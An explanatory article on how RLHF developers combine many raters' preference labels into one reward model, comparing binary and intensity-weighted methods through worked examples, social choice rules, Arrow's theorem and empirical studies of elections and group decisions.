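# Combining many raters' preferences into one reward model: binary labels and intensity-weighted methods

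## What is being combined when many raters train one reward model?

A reward model gives any response to a prompt a single numerical score. Companies that build language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people, called raters, annotators or labellers, to judge sample responses, fit the reward model to those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. One reason for using this method, given by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

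Raters disagree, but a reward model gives each response only one score, so their preferences have to be combined. Developers often do this using only binary labels, which record which of two responses each rater preferred but not how strongly. It is disputed whether these labels are enough to determine what the group would choose, or what would serve it best.

### One prompt, from sampling to training

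In an invented example, a user writes that she feels better and asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressant. The developer samples two responses from a language model. Response A explains the risks and gives a week-by-week schedule for lowering the dose. Response B is short and tells her to see her doctor before changing anything. Ten raters read both responses; seven prefer A and three prefer B.

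*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an open NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, in which three to five people judged each pair of responses. Each rater either chose one of six grades, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better") with no grade for a tie, or rejected both responses as invalid. The team kept the three scores closest together and discarded the pair if those three spread over more than two points. Otherwise, it averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the published data, but the team did not train on them.

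This stage removes much of the disagreement between raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same procedure to an earlier dataset and measured agreement before and after using weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after removing outlying scores and the 10% of pairs with too wide a spread, and to 0.878 after also removing the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which were 22% of the samples. The final figure describes the remaining pairs more than the raters, because pairs with scores such as −3, −1, 2 and 3, or −1, −1 and 1, were excluded before the reward model was trained.

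A developer who keeps the antidepressant pair must then choose how to record the ten opinions. Merging reduces them to one label, usually by majority vote, which here gives "A". Pooling keeps all ten as separate training examples, seven for A and three for B. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares reward models trained each way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent systems merge by majority vote and disregard the size of the split as noise.

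The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To connect those numbers to the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

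Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of $-\log P$ over all labels. At a gap of 1, each label for A adds 0.31 to that sum and each label for B adds 1.31. If only the ten pooled labels affect the scores, the sum is smallest when the predicted probability of A is exactly 0.7, which means a gap of $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. With a single merged label for A, the sum keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the other pairs in the data and the limits of the training run restrict the gap.

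In the last stage the developer trains the language model to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Liu, Shi and Sun write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the language model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities lie, and $\tau$ sets the price of drift. The ideal solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. Suppose A and B started out equally likely. With $\tau = 1$, a gap of 0.85 makes A about 2.3 times as likely as B, the same ratio as among the raters. With $\tau = 0.1$, A becomes more than 4,000 times as likely, and users who share the minority's view will practically never see B. Halpern and colleagues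 warn of this effect: an error in merging that looks small in the scores can become large in the language model's behaviour.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities. It uses the same labels, so the problem of combining different raters' labels remains.

### Four records of one opinion

Suppose we add a response C, which tells the user that she can stop today, and one of the seven raters who prefer A values A at 8, B at 7 and C at 2. These numbers are utilities, which represent how much a person values an outcome. The differences between them represent preference intensity, or how much more the rater values one response than another. Instead of the rater's utilities, a dataset contains one of the following:

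| Record | What she enters | What survives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | A over B | The direction of her preference | The size of the gap; "A over C" looks just the same |
| Graded label | A slightly better than B; A much better than C | Direction and rough size | The exact size, and how good any response is in itself |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A 4, B 4, C 1 | The rough level of each response | Her preference for A over B |
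| Ranking | A, B, C | The order of all three | That B is close to A and far from C |

Ordinal information gives only the order of a rater's preferences. If she ranks A above B and B above C, her ranking fits the utilities 8, 7 and 2 as well as it fits 8, 3 and 2. Cardinal information also includes the sizes of the differences. One classical way to define those sizes uses gambles. If she would be equally content with B for certain and with a gamble that yields A five times in six and C otherwise, then B's utility lies five sixths of the way from C's to A's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if maximizing the expected value of such a utility. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert objects that raters satisfy essentially none of the conditions, since their preferences drift, depend on framing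 and combine many qualities into one judgement. Utility is best treated here as an idealization that makes the arguments precise.

Ties like the one in the rating row are common. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters scored each response separately and also compared the two. In 45.5% of the cases where both responses had the same helpfulness score, the comparison still showed a consistent preference for one of them. Unlike comparisons, ratings show whether both responses are good or both are poor.

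Many developers collect more detailed preference ratings than they use in training. Lambert describes a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a tie, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### Intensity, confidence and disagreement

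A rater may choose a grade such as "slightly better" because she thinks little is at stake between two responses (low intensity) or because she is unsure of her judgement (low confidence). One rater may be certain that A reads a little better. Another may doubt whether A's schedule is safe, but think B is far better if the schedule is unsafe. Both might choose "slightly better" for the response they prefer, and the second rater's grade would then hide how much she thinks depends on the schedule's safety.

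Datasets often don't separate how strongly raters prefer a response from how confident they are, or either of these from disagreement between raters. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded pairs whose average score rounded to zero, treating them as "low-confidence preferences". But three fully confident raters would give scores of −1, −1 and 1 if their preferences were mild and one disagreed with the other two. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests three signals of preference strength separately: the rater's stated grade, the rater's response time, and agreement among the four raters of each pair. Response time was not a useful signal in that dataset.

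*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether the strength grades in HelpSteer3 are informative. It set aside one rater at a time, kept the pairs on which all the others agreed about which response was better, and checked whether the strength of preference predicted that the missing rater would agree too. The result supports treating the grades as informative, but it does not show that they are evenly spaced or that a grade can serve as a probability of being right.

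Seven labels for A and three for B can also reflect two kinds of disagreement. Raters may disagree about whether the schedule in A is medically sound, which is a factual question that some of them have got wrong. They may also disagree about whether an assistant should give a schedule at all to someone it cannot examine, and on this well-informed people want different things. More raters help with the factual question. If each is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time. On the question of what an assistant should do, more raters only measure the split more precisely.

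Standard training assumes the factual reading. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual Bradley–Terry formula has all raters share one preference mechanism. A common refinement multiplies the score gap between two responses by a reliability parameter $\beta$ for each rater, so that at a gap of 1 a rater with $\beta = 3$ picks the higher-scoring response 95% of the time instead of 73%. This refinement still assumes one underlying score, so a rater who persistently disagrees with the others is classed as unreliable, whatever her reasons.

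Which reading is right depends on what the developer wants the raters for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is an example of the first role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidates partly by how often the candidates agreed with them. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. He thinks a merged yes-or-no label is usually enough when raters extend the designers' judgement or supply evidence about facts. When raters are evidence of what a community thinks, he holds that the reward model has to include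 the share on each side, because the developer is trying to estimate how opinion is divided. For raters with authority, he leaves the choice between a merged label and shares to further moral argument.

### What "the group's preference" could mean

Suppose the ten raters are honest and well informed but still disagree. The seven value A at 8 and B at 7, like the rater above. The other three fear that the schedule will hurt someone, so they value A at 1 and B at 9.

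The group's preference could mean whatever these ten people would agree on if they discussed it, which is a prediction about their behaviour. The seven might yield once they heard the objection, or keep their position, or the ten might write a new response that puts the doctor first and keeps the schedule. Raters who label alone leave no record of how such a discussion would go.

Another meaning is the response that a fair rule would select. If each rater has one vote, A wins seven to three, and the justification for choosing A is the procedure itself. Many procedures are possible, and Stanford's online textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the choice among them a value judgement in itself.

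The phrase could also refer to the response with the highest total welfare. The utilities for A add up to 59 and those for B to 76, so B wins. This reading needs the most information, because it requires intensities and requires one rater's 8 to mean roughly what another's does. It also requires that choices track benefit, which they may not. In the textbook's example, a smart pantry observes a user taking Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers a preference for them, but the user would rather eat better and takes them out of habit.

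A method can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. A rule that predicts real committees' decisions may also predict their unfairness, and a rule that maximizes the sum can overrule a large majority. Liu and colleagues treat choosing the target as the central statistical challenge when raters differ, more important than fitting a richer model. They also add other targets, such as separate scores for subgroups or individual users.

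### Merging labels as social choice

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF already does this implicitly. The usual method assumes that all raters report one true reward function with some noise. When the raters' preferences actually differ, fitting one model to their labels amounts to using a voting rule without anyone having deliberately chosen it.

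Raters' conflicting preferences are still combined when each pair gets only one label, because the reward model fits one set of parameters to all the labels. If one rater favours caution on a question about antidepressants and another favours detail on a nearly identical question about sleeping pills, the model's scores for caution and detail will be a compromise between the two raters that depends partly on how many pairs each one judged.

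Conitzer and colleagues propose making the merging step explicit. In one version, a jury ranks several responses to a prompt, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the combined ranking. In another, the developer trains a model to predict how a given person would rate a response, based on that person's characteristics, and then combines the predicted ratings of a sample that represents everyone the system affects. Unlike rankings, which record only order, ratings can also reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. But raters can exaggerate to shift an average. If two raters give a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the third can enter 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4, although the median would stay at 6. Combining rankings has problems too, and Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule avoids them all.

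Social choice theory developed around elections, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how RLHF differs from them. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible prompts and responses are endless, each rater sees a tiny portion of them, and few raters see any given response. The raters also may not resemble the public. An election ends with a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that did not exist when the raters gave their judgements. Dai and Fleisig therefore split the task into generalizing from the judgements to new responses and deciding how to combine judgements that conflict. They find that RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on generalizing.

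Some requirements on voting rules can be adapted to reward models. In an election, unanimity means that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the result ranks that candidate higher. Dai and Fleisig propose a version in which, if everyone in the population, sampled or not, values one alternative above another by more than some margin, the reward model must also score it higher by more than that margin. The requirement that a majority's first choice should win has no clear counterpart, because the reward model does not select a winner.

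The result of combining preferences can depend on how the options are listed. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, the 52% split into 26% and 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that picks the option with the most first choices. Responses sampled from a language model are often near-duplicates, and listing five rewordings of response A beside a single response B can change the outcome in the same way under any rule that is sensitive to duplicates.

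## When do plurality, Borda and summed intensity pick different winners?

In the restaurant example, splitting one option in two changed the winner. Changing only the rule can also change the winner.

### Nine raters, three responses, three winners

In another invented example, a user asks a chatbot to compare three savings accounts. Response A is a table, B is a smaller table with a written summary, and C is plain prose. Of the nine raters, four like tables but would be content with any of the three responses. Three use screen readers, which handle these tables badly, so only C is much use to them. The last two like B's mixture best and find a table alone useless.

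| Number of raters | Ranking | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Plurality selects the option that most people rank first. A has four first places, C has three and B has two, so A wins.

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. B gets 4 points from the raters who like tables, 3 from the screen-reader users and 4 from the last two raters. It wins with 11 points, while A and C have 8 each.

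A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so B is the Condorcet winner. C also beats A by five to four, so A, the plurality winner, loses to both of the others. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win, so it gives a ranking, sometimes with ties, even when there is no Condorcet winner. Here B wins two, C one and A none.

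A weighted-sum rule adds up people's utilities for each option $x$:

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

where $u_i(x)$ is the utility of $x$ to person $i$ and $w_i$ is that person's weight. With equal weights C wins easily, with 48 against 31 for B and 20 for A. The four raters who like tables would each need more than 4.5 times the weight of the others before A won.

| Rule | A | B | C | Selected |
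|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Borda (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Equal-weight sum (utility) | 20 | 31 | 48 | C |

If the screen-reader users valued C at 4 instead of 10, C's total would drop to 30 and B would win the sum as well. All nine rankings would stay the same, and so would every binary label these raters could give. Binary labels therefore can't show whether B or C has the higher total.

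Pairwise label counts are enough for some of the other rules. If every rater labels all three pairs, an option's Borda score is the number of labels in its favour. Five labels prefer B to A and six prefer B to C, so B's score is 11. The same counts give the Condorcet winner and the Copeland ranking. To find the plurality winner, a developer must also know which labels came from the same rater.

With two responses, plurality, Borda and Copeland all reduce to a majority vote. In the antidepressant example, all three select A, while the sum of utilities selects B. So when developers compare responses one pair at a time, switching between these rank-based rules cannot change the result for a single pair, but adding intensity can.

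### Reading Borda points as intensity

The Borda count looks like a rough measure of intensity because an option gets two more points than another when a rater ranks it two places higher, but only one more when it is one place higher. Jean-Charles de Borda, the French mathematician who invented the method, argued for it in much this way in 1781, in a passage quoted by Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) in *Interpreting the Will of the People*. If a voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, the ballot gives no reason to think that B is closer to A than to C, so the counter should treat the two gaps as equal.

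Rankings don't record how much a rater prefers one option to the next, so Borda assumes the gaps between adjacent options are equal. This is right for six of the nine raters. The four who like tables have gaps of 1 and 1, and the two who like the mixture have gaps of 3 and 3. It is badly wrong for the three screen-reader users, who value C 9 points above B but B only 1 point above A.

Borda points also assume that the gap between first and last choice is the same for every rater. That gap is always two points, yet the utilities span 2 for the raters who like tables, 10 for the screen-reader users and 6 for the other two. Nitzan and Nitzan note in *Balancing Democracy* that the implied utilities take an arbitrary form that depends only on rank, and that everyone is assumed to share them.

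We can correct one error at a time to see which one makes C lose. If we give the screen-reader users their true, unequal gaps but keep every rater's span at two points, B still wins with 8.6, against 8 each for A and C. If we instead use each rater's true span but keep the gaps equal, C wins with 36, against 31 for B and 8 for A. In this example, then, the Borda count fails to pick C because it gives raters with little at stake as many points as raters with a lot at stake. Unequal gaps can also decide the result by themselves. If the raters who like tables thought B barely better than C, valuing it at 3.2, B's total with equal spans would fall from 8.6 to 5.4 and B would come last.

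The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival, objected that a Borda contest between Peter and Paul depends partly on votes that compare each of them with Jack. In the example with nine raters, suppose the developer also samples D and E, two slightly clumsier rewordings of C, and every rater places them directly below C. With five options, C scores 26 points, B 23 and A 16. C has overtaken B, although six of the nine raters still prefer B to C. The screen-reader users now rank C three places above B instead of one, but their preference is no stronger than before.

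Comparisons with a third option can carry information, though. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Bernheim, participants chose an option for a group of five people after seeing how each member ranked the options. When the researchers made an option that a participant had not chosen unavailable but left it in the rankings, the participant's choice generally stayed the same. When they deleted it from the rankings too, choices often changed. Ambuehl and Bernheim infer that people judge how strongly someone prefers one option to another partly by where that person ranks an option that most of the group dislikes.

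### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's complaint later became a formal condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. When there are at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

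- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It returns a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning no person whose preferences always become the group's.

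Head-to-head majority voting can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose three raters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Plurality, Borda and Copeland always return a consistent ranking but violate independence.

The theorem proves that every rule must fail in some cases, but not that it will fail often. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) scored five rules on how closely they met the independence and unanimity conditions in Scottish local elections. Borda most often had the highest score on both, even though Condorcet accused it of violating independence. The other four rules included plurality but not head-to-head majority voting.

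Binary labels fit Arrow's independence condition closely. Under that condition, a rule that ranks A against B may use only which of the two each rater prefers. Labels on A and B record this preference and leave out ranks and intensities, which the rule may not use.

Arrow restricted his rules to rankings because he believed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If we reject that belief and allow a rule to use utilities, adding them up meets natural versions of all five conditions. The comparison of B and C uses only people's utilities for B and C, so adding the rewordings D and E leaves the totals at 31 and 48. Ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle, because the totals are ordinary numbers. An option that everyone prefers to another gets a higher total, and with equal weights nobody is a dictator.

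But this way out also requires comparing the size of gaps between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if we can measure the gaps within each person's preferences but cannot compare them between people. In the nine-rater example, the screen-reader users have a span of 10 and the table-lovers have a span of 2. If the screen-reader users' span were really 2 as well, B would win instead of C. Any method that adds raters' reports faces the problem of whether those reports can support such a comparison.

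Nitzan and Nitzan describe a smaller change proposed by the economist Eric Maskin. His modified independence condition lets the group's ranking of two options also depend on how many other options each person places between them. Borda satisfies this condition. The condition lets rank gaps count as a sign of intensity, but it also allows C to overtake B when the developer adds two rewordings.

### When a majority faces an intense minority

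Choosing C over B in the nine-rater example overrules six raters in favor of three. The six prefer B by a combined 10 units of utility, and the three prefer C by a combined 27.

The usual argument for siding with the six is that each person deserves an equal say. Under majority voting, nobody has to prove how much they care, and nobody can gain influence by exaggerating. One of two further arguments that Nitzan and Nitzan mention is Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why a majority of independent and mostly reliable raters does better on a factual question than one rater. The theorem gives the six little support here, because the screen-reader users are not mistaken about what they can read.

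The other argument for majority rule is utilitarian. If you don't know which side of future votes you will be on, and have no reason to expect minorities to care more than majorities, majority rule gives you the best chance of getting what you want. The argument weakens when there is reason to expect the minority to care more, as with screen readers and tables.

The case for the three is that majority rule can make the same people lose every time, over things that hardly matter to the winners. Ambuehl and Bernheim connect Condorcet's criterion with what John Stuart Mill called the "tyranny of the majority" and argue that institutions closer to Borda's rule protect minorities better. One common remedy is to require more than a simple majority, but this favours the existing arrangement.

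Borda can reject an option that a majority ranks first. If five raters rank A, B, C and four rank B, C, A, B beats A by 13 points to 10. Borda can protect a minority in this way only when there are three or more options, and the protection depends on where the minority ranks the options rather than on how strongly it prefers them. It does not help the screen-reader users' favourite in the original nine-rater example.

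Nitzan and Nitzan try to settle the dispute by calculating what each rule costs when it violates the other side's principle. Suppose a majority prefers $x$ to $y$, but $y$ has more Borda points. Write $N(x,y)$ for the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$, and $B(x)$ for the Borda score of $x$. The cost of following the majority is the lost Borda advantage, and the cost of following Borda is the lost majority advantage:

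$$\text{majority rule: } \frac{B(y)-B(x)}{B(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{Borda: } \frac{N(x,y)-N(y,x)}{N(x,y)}$$

In their example with three voters and four options, two voters prefer $w$ to $x$, but $x$ has 3 Borda points and $w$ has 2. The cost is one third for following the majority and one half for following Borda, so majority rule is better for that pair. They find that majority rule also has a lower average cost than Borda across many possible groups, and that plurality has a lower cost than majority rule when first places replace Borda points as the sign of intensity. With three options and 10,001 simulated voters, however, the average costs of majority rule and Borda differed by only 0.001.

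These results depend on treating points as intensity. In the nine-rater example, five raters prefer B to A, but A has four first places to B's two. Under the plurality version of the formulas, the loss from following the majority is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5, and the loss from following plurality is (5 − 4)/5, or 0.2, so the calculation favours A. Yet the four raters who prefer A do so by only 1 unit each, 4 in total, while the other five prefer B by a combined 15. The formula treats the group with less at stake as an intense minority. Nitzan and Nitzan's analysis is informative about the losses from using rank-based substitutes for intensity, but it does not establish whether majority rule is better or worse than adding people's actual utilities.

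Ambuehl and Bernheim instead tested which rules people use when choosing for others. Their participants assigned work tasks to groups of five, or directed a contribution to a Swiss political party on a group's behalf. Most participants' choices best fit a scoring rule, which gives a fixed number of points to each rank. The two most common were Borda and a rule close to antiplurality, which selects the option with the fewest last places. More than 60% of participants gave more weight to avoiding low ranks than to gaining high ones. Few followed the majority. Samples of the general public in the United States and Sweden gave similar results.

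In the savings example, people who choose this way would pick B, because nobody ranks it last. They would be unlikely to pick C, which four of the nine rank last. So the experiment supports compromise more than favoring intense minorities. But its participants saw only rankings, so they could not know when a minority had much more at stake. They were also outsiders to the groups they chose for, and a group that discusses a decision may follow a different rule.

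### How often the rules disagree on real ballots

It is easy to invent nine raters for whom the rules pick different winners. Real ranked ballots show how often plurality, Borda and majority voting do so in practice, but not how often summing utilities would pick a different winner from those rules, because voters don't record utilities.

Members of the American Psychological Association elect its president by ranking as many of the five candidates as they like. In *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007), the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues used the ballots from the four elections of 1998 to 2001, each with roughly 20,000 voters, to calculate the results under Condorcet's head-to-head method, Borda and plurality.

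Many voters left some candidates unranked, so the researchers had to decide how to interpret the blanks. In one model, they assumed that a voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and is indifferent among the unranked. This choice can matter because incomplete ballots usually don't determine the majority's preferences without an assumption of this kind, as Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) had shown in *On the model dependence of majority preference*.

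The researchers also tested whether small changes in who voted could have changed the results. They drew 10,000 random samples from the estimated distribution of ballots, each as large as the original election, and applied the rules to every sample. *Behavioural social choice*, a later paper by the same group (Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues), gives the most frequent ranking under each rule and the share of samples in which all three rules had the same winner. The numbers in the rankings below stand for the five candidates.

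| Election | Condorcet ranking | Borda ranking | Plurality ranking | Samples with one winner under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 | Over 99% |
| 1999 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 | 4, 3, 1, 5, 2 | 79% |
| 2000 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4 | Over 99% |
| 2001 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 | Over 99% |

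The three rules agreed on the winner in every election the researchers examined, and there was no sign of a majority cycle. When the researchers simulated voters with random preferences, the rules agreed only 46% of the time, or less under other assumptions about incomplete ballots. They argue that theorists had made disagreement look common by relying on such random preferences, which leave all the candidates exactly tied in the population.

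The methods agree less below first place. In 1998, candidate 5 came last under Condorcet and Borda but second under plurality. The plurality rankings of 1998, 1999 and 2000 were also fragile, each appearing in only about 70% to 80% of the samples.

Later APA elections mostly fit the pattern. Regenwetter and colleagues found near-certain agreement on the winner in 2002, 2003 and 2004. In 2005, under the same reading of blanks, Condorcet and Borda chose one candidate and plurality another, and all three agreed in only 2% of samples. When the researchers counted a preference between two candidates only if the voter had ranked both, agreement rose to 63%. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, compared seven rules on 12 APA elections and again found strong agreement, especially on the best and worst candidates, even in relatively small samples of ballots.

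*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for a larger collection of elections. Its five methods all picked the same winner in 85.4% of 521 single-winner elections. Where there was a Condorcet winner, Borda selected it 94.8% of the time and plurality 91.3%. Plurality and Borda agreed in 89.4% of all the elections, but in only 76.8% of a subset of 69 held by trade unions and similar organizations. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) cites another study of American elections, in which plurality and one version of Borda agreed about 76% of the time.

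Some of this agreement comes from the ballots rather than the rules. Calia and colleagues found that 41.8% of voters in a set of 430 elections ranked only one candidate. Such a ballot contains little more than a plurality vote, and if everyone voted that way, all the rules would agree. The set also includes races that were barely contested. A rater who compares every pair of responses supplies a full ranking, so the rules might disagree more often for raters than for these voters.

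Plurality and Borda have picked different winners in close elections. In the APA's 2007 election, James Bray had the most first-place votes and beat every rival head to head, but he got only 51% of the votes against the closest one and lost the Borda count to that rival by 39,424 points to 39,518. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, plurality, instant runoff and Borda each picked a different winner. Kurt Wright had the most first-place votes, with 2,953. The city used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, and it elected Bob Kiss. Andy Montroll, a compromise candidate like response B, had only 2,063 first-place votes, but he won the Borda count and beat both rivals head to head, Kiss by 4,067 votes to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

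The rules agree so often mainly because most elections have a Condorcet winner and most rules tend to select it. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that when there was no such winner, average agreement fell by 0.27 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all but one pair of rules. How often a Condorcet winner exists depends heavily on who is voting and on what. According to *BallotRank* (2026), 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had one, but only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service did. It would be risky to assume that a handful of raters judging chatbot responses will behave like voters in a public election.

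A reward model must also score every response, so the full ranking matters as well as the winner. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) compared the full rankings produced by Borda and the Kemeny rule in 1,070 Scottish elections. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that conflicts least with voters' head-to-head preferences. The two methods gave identical rankings in 74.6% of the elections.

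## Which rule best predicts what real groups choose?

Unlike an election, which has a counting rule fixed in advance, a committee or a group of friends usually talks until it agrees. Researchers can still record what each member wanted before the discussion and test which rule would have predicted the decision. In a study of 79 student groups choosing a travel destination, averaging the members' scores was the most accurate of the simple rules, but its prediction was still wrong for more than half of the groups.

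A group's choice helps identify its rule only if the candidate rules predict different winners. In most of the APA elections, plurality, Borda and majority voting picked the same winner, so any of them would have predicted it. A weighted sum is also hard to test because it can fit almost any choice if researchers can set the weights freely. Suppose the nine raters in the savings example met and settled on B. An equal-weight sum predicts C, by 48 to 31. But if the two raters who like B's mixture counted five times as much as the others, B would win by 79 to 72. Because one decision can't refute a weighted sum, researchers have to estimate the weights on some decisions and test them on others.

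### Weighted sums and the polarization model

The weighted linear model uses the weighted-sum rule to predict the group's rating of an option, $G(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$. The simplest version gives each of the $n$ members a weight of $1/n$, so there are no weights to estimate. Another version fits the weights to the group's behaviour. For example, if four members of a university department rate ten job candidates separately and then together, a regression can find the four weights that best reproduce the joint ratings. A weight of 0.5 would mean that the group's rating rises by half a point for each extra point from that member. Ten ratings are few for estimating four weights, so a good fit may be largely due to chance.

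A sum also assumes that one member's satisfaction can fully make up for another's disappointment. Nguyen (2014), in *Using Social Choice Function Vs. Social Welfare Function To Aggregate Individual Preferences*, sets out a multiplicative alternative that drops this assumption:

$$1 + kG(x) = \prod_i \left(1 + k\,w_i\,u_i(x)\right)$$

Here utilities run from 0 to 1, and $k$ takes the value that makes $G$ equal 1 when every member's utility is 1. For two members with weights of 0.4 each, $k$ is 1.25 and the formula becomes $0.4u_1 + 0.4u_2 + 0.2u_1u_2$. An option worth 1 to one member and 0 to the other scores 0.40, while an option worth 0.5 to both scores 0.45. An equal-weight sum would give the two options the same score.

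Nguyen applied several rules to the preferences of a nine-member company board considering five product proposals. Averaged utilities, Borda and Copeland ranked all five proposals in the same order, and Nguyen concludes that complex methods of measuring utility may be unnecessary. Agreement between the rules in one case is weak evidence for that conclusion. Nguyen also did not compare the rankings with a decision by the board, so the exercise can't show which rule predicts best.

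Group polarization, an effect described in the psychological literature, might make a weighted average err systematically. Discussion pushes a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Rao and Steckel (1991), in *A Polarization Model for Describing Group Preferences*, built this effect into a model of group ratings and found that the result is essentially the weighted linear model plus an intercept.

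A simplified version shows where an intercept can come from. Let $m(x)$ be the weighted average of the members' ratings, with weights that add up to 1, let $K$ be a neutral point on the scale, and let $\varphi$ be the strength of polarization. If discussion moves the group away from the neutral point in proportion to how far it already was, then

$$G(x) = m(x) + \varphi\,(m(x) - K) = (1+\varphi)\sum_i w_i\, u_i(x) - \varphi K$$

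With $K = 5$ and $\varphi = 0.2$, the weights now add up to 1.2 and the intercept is −1, so an option that averages 8 gets a group rating of 8.6, and one that averages 4 gets 3.8.

Rao and Steckel tested their model in two experiments, one on selecting candidates for a faculty post and one on selecting a restaurant. In both, the polarization model predicted better for most of the groups, though that count doesn't show how much better. In the simplified version above, polarization stretches the ratings but never changes their order, so the group picks the same option as it would without polarization. The intercept is added to every rating, so it cancels out when the group compares two candidates or two AI responses. It could still determine whether a department hires anyone at all, if the department hires only candidates rated above 8.5.

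### Students choosing where to travel

The most direct comparison of rules comes from research on group recommender systems, which suggest films, restaurants or trips to several people at once. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) used records of 282 people in 79 groups at several European universities. Each participant first judged ten travel destinations alone. They then formed groups of up to five and talked face to face until they picked one destination to visit together. They could not see their earlier answers during the discussion.

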